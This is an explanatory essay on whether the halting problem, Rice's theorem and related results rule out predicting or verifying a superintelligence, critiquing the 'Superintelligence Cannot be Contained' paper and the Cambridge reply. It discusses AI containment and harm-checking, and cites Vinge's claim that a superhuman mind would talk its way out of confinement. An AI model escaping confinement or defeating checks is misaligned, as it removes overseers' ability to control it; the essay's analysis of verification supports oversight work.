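# Do the limits of computability and knowledge prevent us from predicting a superintelligence?

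## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence cannot be predicted?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Several authors hold that people could never predict what such an agent would do, and some claim mathematical proof. They cite Kurt Gödel's theorems on what cannot be proved from a set of axioms (1931), the theorems of Alan Turing (1936) and Henry Rice (1953) on what no program can determine about other programs, and Claude Shannon's theory of information (1948). The claim matters to AI safety because anyone who wants to approve, confine or correct a powerful system first needs some idea of how it will behave.

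The best-known version of the claim rests on the experience of science fiction writers, not on a theorem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce minds greater than ours within thirty years, and wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded". Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, reported that writers who seriously tried to extrapolate technology soon found they could not say what came next. Their experience is evidence that prediction is hard, but Vinge still made predictions. In the same paper, he argues that a superhuman mind would talk its way out of confinement, and that such minds would probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech.

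Four decades earlier, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a more modest kind of unpredictability. To the objection that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He traced the objection to the false assumption that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Yet he also held that anyone who knows a digital computer's state and its inputs can work out every later state. These claims are consistent because Turing had the machine in front of him but had not done the calculation. Vinge's novelists had no machine or code from which to calculate anything.

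### Who predicts what, from what, and how reliably

The claim that a superintelligence is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies the predictor, the information available to the predictor (the code, a record of past behaviour, or only the goals), what is being predicted, and how often the predictions must be right. Predictions also differ in kind. An exact prediction specifies the particular action a system will take. An outcome prediction specifies the result but not the actions that lead to it. A property check determines whether the system has a stated feature, such as never causing harm, for all the inputs in question.

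Chess illustrates the differences. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, uses Deep Blue to distinguish predicting moves from predicting results. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did, so its programmers had to give up that ability when they built it. They still knew that it would steer the game towards a win. The table below considers a similar program with no random element and a fixed search depth, and varies the other details.

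| Predictor, and what they have | Prediction | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spectator who knows only that the program plays to win | Its next move | Right every time | Fails |
| The same spectator | That it will beat a club player | Right nearly every time | Succeeds |
| An engineer with the code, the position and an identical computer | Its next move | Right every time | Succeeds, by running the code |
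| An engineer with the code, the position and a pencil | Its next move | Right every time, before the game ends | Fails for lack of time |
| A mathematician with the code | That it will never play an illegal move in any game | Certain | May succeed, by proof |

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. This is a demanding standard of prediction. He grants that statistical prediction can beat chance, and he quotes replies to Vinge that concern outcomes instead of actions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought one could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would partly behave as economic theory expects. Michael Nielsen proposed to start by excluding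 whatever the laws of physics forbid. A proof about exact actions would not refute Bostrom's forecast, though the forecast may well be wrong, since nobody has had a case to check it against.

### Programs, machines and proofs

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows without judgement. One instruction in Turing's paper makes the machine add the number in one storage position to the number in another and put the result back. Another makes it jump to a different instruction if a certain position contains zero. Jumps like this let a short program run for a very long time, because the machine can repeat the same instructions until some condition holds.

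A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of squares, as long as the computation requires, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, a machine that changes every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 as it moves right, and halts at the first blank square, turns 0110 into 1001. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that whatever an algorithm can compute, some Turing machine can compute too.

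A universal machine can run any program given to it as input. If its tape contains the rules of the digit-flipping machine followed by 0110, it leaves 1001 on the tape, just as the digit-flipping machine would. A laptop is a familiar approximation, since it can run a chess program and then a payroll program without being rewired.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof whose application a machine can check. Chess can be treated as a small formal system, with the starting position as the axiom and the legal moves as the rules. A list of moves is then a proof that a given position can arise, and a program can check it line by line without understanding strategy. Reasoning about the rules can prove more than any list of games could, because it can establish a property of every possible game without playing one. For example, a bishop moves diagonally, and every diagonal step lands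 on a square of the same colour, so a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares in every game.

### Four obstacles

Arguments that a superintelligence cannot be predicted often conflate four obstacles: undecidability, intractability, missing information, and a predictor less intelligent than the system it is predicting. These obstacles have different causes and different remedies.

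A yes-or-no problem is undecidable when no single algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. Suppose a tournament organiser wants software that takes any chess program and reports whether it will ever return a move or run forever. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, so no such software can be right about every possible entry. The organiser may still find the answer for each program that is actually entered. A rule that stops every program when its clock runs out settles the question for all of them. Undecidability is a property of the whole collection of questions, and it gives no reason to think that any particular chess program is hard to check.

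Intractable problems can be solved in principle, but the computation would take too long to carry out. In chess, with about thirty legal moves at each turn, ten moves by each side make roughly 3.5 × 10^29 lines of play, and a computer that examined a billion lines a second would need about eleven trillion years to list them. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of these lines. Anyone who wants a guarantee about all of them has to find a proof that doesn't require checking each one.

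The output of a short program can be hard to predict. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, regardless of how long that program takes to run. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The first million digits of π look like the coin flips, but their complexity is low because a short program prints them too. The games that two chess programs with no random element will play against each other are similar to π. The code of both programs, plus a few instructions to start them, generates every move, but a person can read all of that code without learning how a single game will go.

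Predicting a program's behaviour can require facts that are not in its code, and calculation alone cannot supply them. A chess program's tenth move depends on its opponent's earlier moves. If the program rolls a die to choose between equally good moves, its choice also depends on the result of the roll. Turing remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a machine that uses the digits of π to make its choices behaves much the same. He thought the physical world was harder to predict than any digital machine. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, while small errors in a description of a computer do not grow in this way.

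A predictor who lacks facts can still assign a probability to each possibility. In chess, White has twenty legal first moves. As Arbital points out, a forecaster who gives each move a 5 per cent chance is sure to be well calibrated, because over many games, moves given a 5 per cent chance will occur 5 per cent of the time. But this forecast is nearly useless. A better forecaster stays calibrated while putting most of the probability on a few moves, which lowers the forecast's entropy, Shannon's measure of average uncertainty in bits.

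Lower intelligence is the hardest of the four to define. Turing wrote in 1948 that a person with pencil, paper and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could carry out a superintelligent program by hand, given its code, its inputs and an enormous amount of time. But a weaker mind lacks the shortcuts that would let it reach the same answers without all that work. A grandmaster can see a winning sacrifice that a beginner misses, given the same board and the same ten minutes. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that only runs faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from a strongly superhuman one, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Vinge's principle is based on this obstacle. It holds that we cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, so we must judge its design without knowing its exact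 actions. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed domains in which people may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child can learn to play perfectly, and a superintelligence could not play any better.

### A present-day AI agent in these terms

The core of a present-day AI agent is a language model, a neural network with a finite number of fixed weights. It takes in a limited stretch of text, the context window, and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed system as this network together with a decoding rule, which picks one token, and a context manager, which determines the network's next input. The system adds the token to the text and runs again. Some decoding rules pick the most probable token and others draw at random according to the probabilities,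 though fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable.

Suppose someone sets such an agent to play chess on a website. It produces its reasoning token by token, saves notes on the opponent to a file, calls a chess engine as a tool, and receives the opponent's replies from outside. Anyone with the weights, the text so far and the random seed can in principle compute the next token exactly. But they don't have the opponent's future replies, and the weights don't help predict them.

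An agent's memory and tools affect whether undecidability applies to it. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the fact that a deterministic language model with bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Without further input, such a machine either stops or returns to an earlier state and loops, so an observer with enough time could always find out which. Schuurmans connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. A simple loop fetched a prompt from the memory, ran the model on it, and stored the values it returned. With one instruction prompt for each of fifteen states, the combination simulated a known universal Turing machine, without any change to the model's weights. To prove this, Schuurmans had to check the model's output on only a finite set of prompts,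 so he could predict its output exactly on those prompts while its behaviour in general remained poorly understood.

What an agent can compute also depends on its memory. Cui and colleagues show that an agent that summarises long texts and keeps only the summary has the power of a machine with constant memory, so it cannot reliably tell whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical. Memory that the model can read and rewrite gives it the power of a Turing machine, and so does a tool that runs Python programs, whatever the network is like. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) places a common design between these two in power. Agents of this kind split a task into a limited number of subtasks at each level and cannot look up or revise earlier work. *Neural Paging* (2026) gives a further condition for matching a Turing machine, an external memory that grows with the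 length of the input.

Other researchers attribute more computational power to the network itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that transformers, the type of network behind language models, are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), by Schuurmans and colleagues, extends the claim to a language model with no external memory and unlimited output. Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Cui and colleagues object that most such proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the text, which no deployed network does. They also object that the 2024 construction changes the decoding loop so that a step can add two tokens instead of one. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), Qiao, Yu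 and colleagues prove that a single network of fixed precision is not Turing-complete, but that networks in a loop with a memory and simple tools can be. In their tests of three models on arithmetic, the loop scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than a single response on expressions with thirty operations.

No physical agent is strictly a universal machine, because its storage is finite. Turing replied that one can imagine adding more storage as the work requires. Even with finite storage, prediction can be impractical. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of his day had about 2^165,000 possible states, and nobody can wait for a machine of that size to repeat itself. The practical obstacle to predicting real hardware is therefore intractability, even where the idealised version of the same machine raises undecidable questions.

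Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, assume that a superintelligence's program could simulate a universal machine and would take the state of the world as its input. This assumption is not far-fetched, since a present-day agent with a Python tool, ample storage and a web browser already does both to some extent. But it does not settle how hard an agent is to predict. For example, a chess agent that could run any program, but is designed to run only one chess engine, is no harder to predict than the engine and the opponent.

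## What did Turing and Rice prove about predicting programs?

No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians commonly credit the proof of this result, the undecidability of the halting problem, to Turing's 1936 paper, but in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out that the paper never mentions halting. Turing was interested in machines that print the endless digits of a number, so he designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. This is nearly equivalent to the halting result, because anyone can rewrite a program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.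 Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, and it always finishes. It returns "yes" if p would stop on x and "no" if p would run forever. The text of a program is itself a possible input, so a program can take its own text as input, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. Anyone who had the checker could then write this short program:

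```
opposite(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `opposite` runs on its own text, it calls the checker to find out whether `opposite` stops when given that text. If the checker returns "yes", `opposite` loops forever, and if it returns "no", `opposite` stops at once, so the checker is wrong either way. The argument assumes nothing about how the checker works, so it applies to every possible checker.

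A real checker fails on some program, so it does not produce a contradiction. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) lists the ways it can fail: it wrongly predicts that a program will stop, wrongly predicts that it won't, or never gives an answer.

The proof is a diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from every item on a list. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, presents it as an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every input. Each cell records what happens when that program runs on that input. The program `opposite` reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program runs on its own text, so its behaviour differs from every row in at least one place. If some program could fill in the table, `opposite` would also be a program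 and would have its own row, which is a contradiction. The table is therefore well defined, but no program can fill it in.

Anyone who runs a program for long enough will see it stop if it ever does, but no amount of waiting will confirm that it never stops. Some endless runs are easy to recognise, because a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration (state, head position and tape) will repeat itself forever. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the difficulty of the halting problem comes from programs that never stop and never repeat a configuration. One of their examples searches for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints another digit whenever it finds a new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many twin primes, so nobody knows whether this program will eventually print its last digit and then search forever without finding another pair.

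### From stopping to everything a program computes

In 1953 Rice extended the result from stopping to almost any question about what a program computes. His theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's results, so two programs that return the same output on every input, and run forever on the same inputs, either both have the property or both lack it. The property must also be non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and some don't. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds one to whatever number it receives. Another example, from Valmari (2013), *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, is whether a program is a correct C++ syntax checker.

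The proof is a reduction, which shows that a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem. Take the property of adding one, and suppose that someone has a perfect checker for it. Given any program p and input x, write this new program:

```
wrapper(n):
    run p on x, and ignore the result
    return n + 1
```

If p stops on x, the wrapper gets to its second line and adds one to every n. If p runs forever on x, the wrapper never gets there and returns nothing for any n. Someone could therefore find out whether p stops on x, without running p, by giving the wrapper's text to the checker. Since no program can solve the halting problem for every p and x, the perfect checker for adding one cannot exist either.

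The same method works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers. Suppose the property doesn't hold for a program that loops forever on every input. Some other program, k, must have it, because the property is non-trivial. If we change the wrapper's second line to run k on n and return the result, the wrapper behaves like k when p stops on x and like the endless loop when p doesn't. It therefore has the property exactly when p stops on x. If the endless loop does have the property, we choose a k that lacks it and reverse the checker's answers.

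This proof treats the wrapper and k as equivalent because they compute the same thing, even though their code differs and the wrapper takes longer. So the theorem does not apply to questions about a program's code or running time. A short script can count a program's lines or check whether it takes more than a thousand steps on a particular input. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) states both of Rice's conditions in the phrase "nontrivial, semantic property", where "semantic" refers to what the program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from these theorems that no one can check an arbitrary program for harm, but they state Rice's theorem too broadly, for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Having fewer than a hundred states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can check it by counting.

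Checking a program's text can sometimes settle a question about its behavior. It is undecidable in general whether a program will ever carry out an instruction to delete a file, for the same reason as Turing's question about printing a 0. But it is easy to check whether the program's text contains such an instruction. If the language doesn't let programs create new instructions or call outside software, a program without that instruction will never delete a file.

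### The order of "every" and "some"

Turing's argument shows that for every checker, there is some program that it gets wrong or cannot answer. That program may be different for each checker, so it does not follow that there is a single program that every checker fails on. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

The program `opposite` contains the text of the checker it defeats, and a different checker may have no trouble with it. Valmari shows that any single failure can be repaired. If a checker fails on some program, we can add a line that returns the right answer for that program and otherwise runs the old checker, so no program defeats every checker. But Turing's argument applies to the new checker as well, so it must fail on some other program. Because this is true after any number of repairs, every checker fails on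 infinitely many programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that the theorem does not prevent anyone from predicting whether particular programs halt.

The theorem can still limit prediction when there is only one program to check. In 1958, Davis defined a separate halting problem for each machine, in which the machine stays the same and its starting conditions vary. This problem is also undecidable for a universal machine, because its inputs include every other program. An AI agent that runs any Python code users send it acts as a universal machine, if we idealise its memory as unlimited. No single method can predict, for every possible request, whether the agent will finish, though a particular request may be easy to predict.

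### Why a single question is never undecidable

Once a program and its input are both fixed, whether the program halts is a yes-or-no question that is always decidable in the technical sense. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, explains that some algorithm must output the correct answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. For example, if one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is correct, and decidability requires only that such a program exist.

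The same reasoning covers any finite list of questions, as *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, explains. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 2^20, or about a million, possible lists of answers. A separate program could print each list, and one of these programs prints the right one. A problem can therefore be undecidable only if it has infinitely many instances. Such a problem may still have an algorithm for each of its parts, but no general way to find that algorithm. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) describes an example from physics in which each fixed size of a quantum system's basic components has its own algorithm, but no single algorithm works for all sizes.

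Knowing that a question is "decidable" in this sense is little help to anyone who needs the answer. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers have built a Turing machine with only 25 states that tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds an exception. Whether this machine halts is technically decidable, but nobody knows the answer after almost three centuries of work on the conjecture. Someone who has to approve a program needs an answer they have reason to trust, and the theorems of Turing and Rice do not determine when they can get one.

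### What a checker can still do

Any question about what a program does within a fixed number of steps is decidable. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. We can also find out whether it prints a certain word in that time, on any finite list of inputs. This may take an enormous amount of computation, but it is always possible in principle.

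Halting is also decidable for machines with finite memory, since without outside input they must eventually stop or repeat a state. With n bits of memory this happens within 2^n steps, so a checker could determine whether any isolated digital computer halts by running it for that many steps. But 300 bits (less than 38 bytes) already allow about 2 × 10^90 states, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for anyone to go through one by one.

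Some 300-bit machines are still easy to predict. Suppose a machine starts with the largest number it can store, subtracts one at each step and stops at zero. We can tell by reasoning that it will stop, without going through its states one by one, even though the run would outlast the universe.

A programmer can also work in a language where every program stops, such as one that allows loops only when the number of repetitions is fixed in advance and doesn't let procedures call themselves. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) reports that halting is also decidable for Turing machines with only two states and two symbols.

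Some questions about a program remain undecidable even when it is guaranteed to halt. Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer, suspected of sabotage, who delivers the software for a railway switch along with its source code. The software might send a trolley towards a group of workers after some rare sequence of signals. A robot guard must keep the engineer in custody if the software would ever do this, and release her otherwise. She truthfully promises that the software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input, but even with this promise, no algorithm gets every such case right.

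To see why, suppose the software responds to a sequence of m signals by running some unrelated program for m steps, and sends the trolley towards the workers only if that program has stopped by then. The software finishes promptly on every input. But a dangerous sequence exists exactly when the unrelated program eventually stops, so a perfect guard would solve the halting problem. The difficulty arises because the input can be any length. If the switch accepts at most ten signals, the guard can try every possible sequence.

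A guard who may refuse to release some honest engineers has an easier task. A sound verifier never approves a system that lacks the required property, though it may fail to approve one that has it. Valmari studies a similar kind of checker for halting, which may return "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and is never wrong when it returns "yes" or "no". A checker that always returns "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless, so the value of such a tool depends on how often it returns "yes" or "no". If the guard released engineers only after a sound verifier approved their code, no saboteur would get through. Some honest engineers would have to rewrite their software in a form the verifier could handle, which is often a reasonable request.

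### The fifth busy beaver

Mathematicians have tested how far sound checking can go on a problem designed to be uncomputable. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. No algorithm computes this number, called the busy beaver value, for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any such machine halts on that tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt.

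The individual values are ordinary numbers, and mathematicians have proved that S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of S(4)'s value in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the number of steps taken by the best machine known at the time. An online collaboration, mostly of people without academic posts, completed that proof in 2024.

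Blanchard and colleagues describe how the collaborators reduced about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and differences in rules that a machine never uses. The collaborators then wrote a series of programs called deciders, each of which returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, and passed every machine through the series until one of them settled it. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Like the argument about the chess bishop that stays on light squares, finding such a set proves that the machine never halts without following its infinite run.

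None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it one step at a time. The collaborators carried out the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. Anyone who accepts the result has to trust Coq, one widely accepted axiom, and a 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. They do not have to trust the deciders, because the proof establishes that the deciders are correct.

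The sixth value is much harder. There are about 33 billion six-state machines to settle, and in 2025 about 1,214 remained, even after some 2,000 individual proofs. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down to a whole number, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody knows how to prove whether that happens. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule.

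A forecaster can still be nearly certain, without a proof, that Antihydra never halts. If the odd and even numbers turn up as they would in a random sequence, the chance that it ever halts is about 1 in 10^224,394,395. The estimate depends on that assumption, however, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can give a 100 per cent chance of halting to machines that provably never halt.

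Some of the six-state machines that do halt are also hard to analyze. The current record holder runs for more steps than a tower of exponents, 2^2^2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could simulate such a run step by step, so finding a longer one may require new methods. Researchers have also built a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory lead to a contradiction. By one of Gödel's theorems, the value of S(748) therefore cannot be proved from those axioms, assuming they are consistent. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they present this as continuing a long tradition of such predictions.

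### Are hard programs rare?

The busy beaver deciders settled all but thirteen of the five-state machines, which might suggest that hard programs are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved a result that seems to support this. For one common type of Turing machine, they found a fast method that decides halting for a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

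The proof is less encouraging than the result, because it relies on machines whose tape has a left-hand end, where the head starts. In a randomly chosen program, the head is as likely to move left as right each time the machine enters a new state, so at first it wanders at random. A random walk will eventually go past the end of the tape, and the computation then breaks down. Nearly all large random programs fail this way before they do anything interesting, so the method only has to run them until they fail. The argument does not work if the tape is infinite in both directions, which Hamkins and Miasnikov call unsatisfactory. For such machines, they could show only that at least 13.5 per cent of large programs are easy to decide, because these contain no rule that leads to halting and so never halt.

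Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described the case of a tape infinite in both directions as still open and explained why the choice of machine matters so much. The halting problem is undecidable in every general-purpose programming language, but the proportion of hard programs depends on the language. Valmari illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++, in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost all SpaciousC++ programs are therefore trivial to check, yet the language can express as much as C++, because anyone can translate a C++ program into it by adding spaces.

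Other languages give the opposite result. Using earlier work by Nancy Lynch, Valmari shows this for any language in which a program may carry a block of raw data at the end of its text. Each such language has a fixed proportion of hard programs, and every checker that is never wrong must return "I don't know" for at least that proportion once the programs are long enough. Theorems about "most programs" therefore do not establish whether a program somebody wants to check will be easy or hard, because they count every possible text equally and programmers do not choose their programs at random.

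### Programs written to be checked

Engineers can make checking easier by writing a program and its proof together. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, behaves as its specification requires. C is a general-purpose language, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can check every C program against such a specification. But they only had to prove it for one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind.

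In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the kernel's assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. A fault in any of these could make the system misbehave even if the proof contained no error. The proof also covers only what the specification describes. It does not show that an application running on seL4 is safe, because the kernel will carry out any request the application has permission to make.

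## Does the halting problem mean that no one can check a superintelligence for harm?

A short proof from the halting problem shows that no method can check every possible AI for harm. Whether anyone could check one particular superintelligence is a separate question. Alfonseca and colleagues argue in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that the theorem rules this out too, because a superintelligence could run any program.

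### From halting to harm

They begin with a case that favours the checkers. A superintelligence is perfectly confined, so it can't hurt anyone while experts test it to decide whether to let it out. Could the experts ever be certain that they had decided correctly?

Alfonseca and colleagues make the question exact by defining a function, Harm(R, D), where R is the AI's program and D is its input, which they take to be the state of the world. Harm returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. Another function, Control(R, D), blocks the run when Harm returns "true" and allows it when Harm returns "false". This setup assumes the checker has an exact definition of harm and a complete description of the world, neither of which anyone has, but a perfect checker is impossible even with both.

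The proof uses this program, which takes any program T and input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any instruction that hurts people and finishes in a finite time. Running T can't hurt anyone by itself, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I. If some program could compute Harm for every R and D, we could find out whether T stops on I by giving that program HaltHarm, T and I. By Turing's theorem, no program can do this for every T and I, so no program can compute Harm in every case. This is their Theorem 1, and the proof is correct. HaltHarm is the wrapper from the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of adding one.

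### The step from any program to this AI

Theorem 1 is about all programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would be one program. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two with their Assumption 2. They reason that the AI's program and the state of the world are both "arbitrarily complex", so the program must be able to simulate a universal machine, and its possible inputs must include every input a universal machine could take. They also assume that the program's language contains at least one HarmHumans() operation. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

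Assumption 2 is too weak to support this conclusion, because it concerns what the AI can do, and harm depends on what it does. An AI could run any program a user sends, display the output and do nothing else. It can simulate a universal machine, and its engineers may have written it in a language that has a harmful instruction. But the AI never uses that instruction, and the proof of Theorem 1 assumes that pure computation can't hurt anyone. Harm is therefore false for every input, and a one-line program can return that answer. The result carries over only to an AI whose harmful acts depend on how arbitrary computations turn out, as they do in HaltHarm.

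Some realistic systems would meet this condition. Suppose a bank's agent runs any Python program that a customer sends, then makes whatever transfers the program returns. If we treat the agent's memory as unlimited, no algorithm can determine for every request whether it will lead to a fraudulent transfer. This is true even though there is only one agent, whose own code may be short and familiar.

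The paper also defines "containment" strictly, requiring a controller to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked everything would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition, and neither would a sound verifier that sometimes blocked a harmless run. The corollary therefore rules out only perfect safety without false alarms, which is much less than the title suggests. Later writers have sometimes dropped this qualification. Haider, in the preprint *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the corollary to mean that no strategy could guarantee that an AI will never act harmfully. But never running the AI would guarantee this, and so would a proof that the AI is harmless, if it is simple enough for such a proof to exist.

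A checker doesn't always have to simulate an AI to predict something about its behaviour, just as you don't have to simulate a game of chess to know that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that a checker would have to simulate the AI, but their proof doesn't need this claim.

### Small errors and restricted programs

The paper's details are more modest than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that verifying source code is also incomputable in general, yet programmers make progress on it with approximate methods. They write that the best case for detecting harm is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An error rate describes a collection of programs, so we can infer little from it about the one program that somebody wants to check. The errors also need not be dangerous, since a sound verifier errs only by failing to approve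 safe systems.

They do not expect formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, to help with a superintelligence, because they think it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a program in a Turing-complete language, and they think it would need all of these to help people with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. But the proof about the seL4 kernel concerns a program in C, which is also Turing-complete, so the language is not the obstacle. Size and specification are more serious obstacles, and neither comes from the halting problem. The seL4 kernel is small, and its designers could write down what it should do, whereas nobody has written a specification of "does not harm people" for a system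 that acts in the world.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing the task to identifying busy beavers. When they wrote, no one had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than a five-state machine. It surely would be, but three years later an online collaboration settled every five-state machine, so the example now also shows how much people can prove about particular cases of an uncomputable problem. The comparison is also unfair to engineers, because they can avoid awkward designs, while anyone who wants a busy beaver value has to deal with the most awkward machine of a given size.

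The paper ends with the example of smartphones. Nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people open apps every day, confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot tell us whether it would be justified.

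### The reply from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered the paper the next month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), after many press reports had treated the paper as a refutation of the whole idea of safe AI. CSER traces the core of the argument to Rice and objects that engineers are interested in particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

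CSER recognises that Assumption 2 is meant to block this objection, but replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle just because they could run any program. CSER adds that complex programs can still have unforeseen consequences, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

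The appeal to particular programs is not enough on its own. The bank's agent and HaltHarm are both particular programs, and HaltHarm stays the same throughout the proof of Theorem 1 while T and I vary. Predicting harm across all inputs to either one is still undecidable. CSER's argument therefore depends on the suggestion that engineers leave out arbitrary subroutines.

That is harder than it sounds for a capable system. An agent without a Python tool can still follow a program step by step in its notes, as Turing's disciplined person does with a pencil. Schuurmans showed that an ordinary language model with an external memory can already do this. Hard programs can also arise without the "deliberate effort" to which CSER attributes them. Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody designed, turned up in a systematic search of small machines, and we still don't know whether it halts. But the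 suggestion can still work if engineers limit what the results of such calculations can affect. For example, an agent with no means of making transfers won't make a fraudulent one, whatever program it traces in its notes.

### What a time limit and an input limit buy

Engineers can also remove the undecidability by limiting the length of each request and the time of each run. Suppose an agent receives requests of at most 100 tokens and no other input, and every run ends within an hour. There are then finitely many possible requests, so a checker could run the agent on each one and look for harm.

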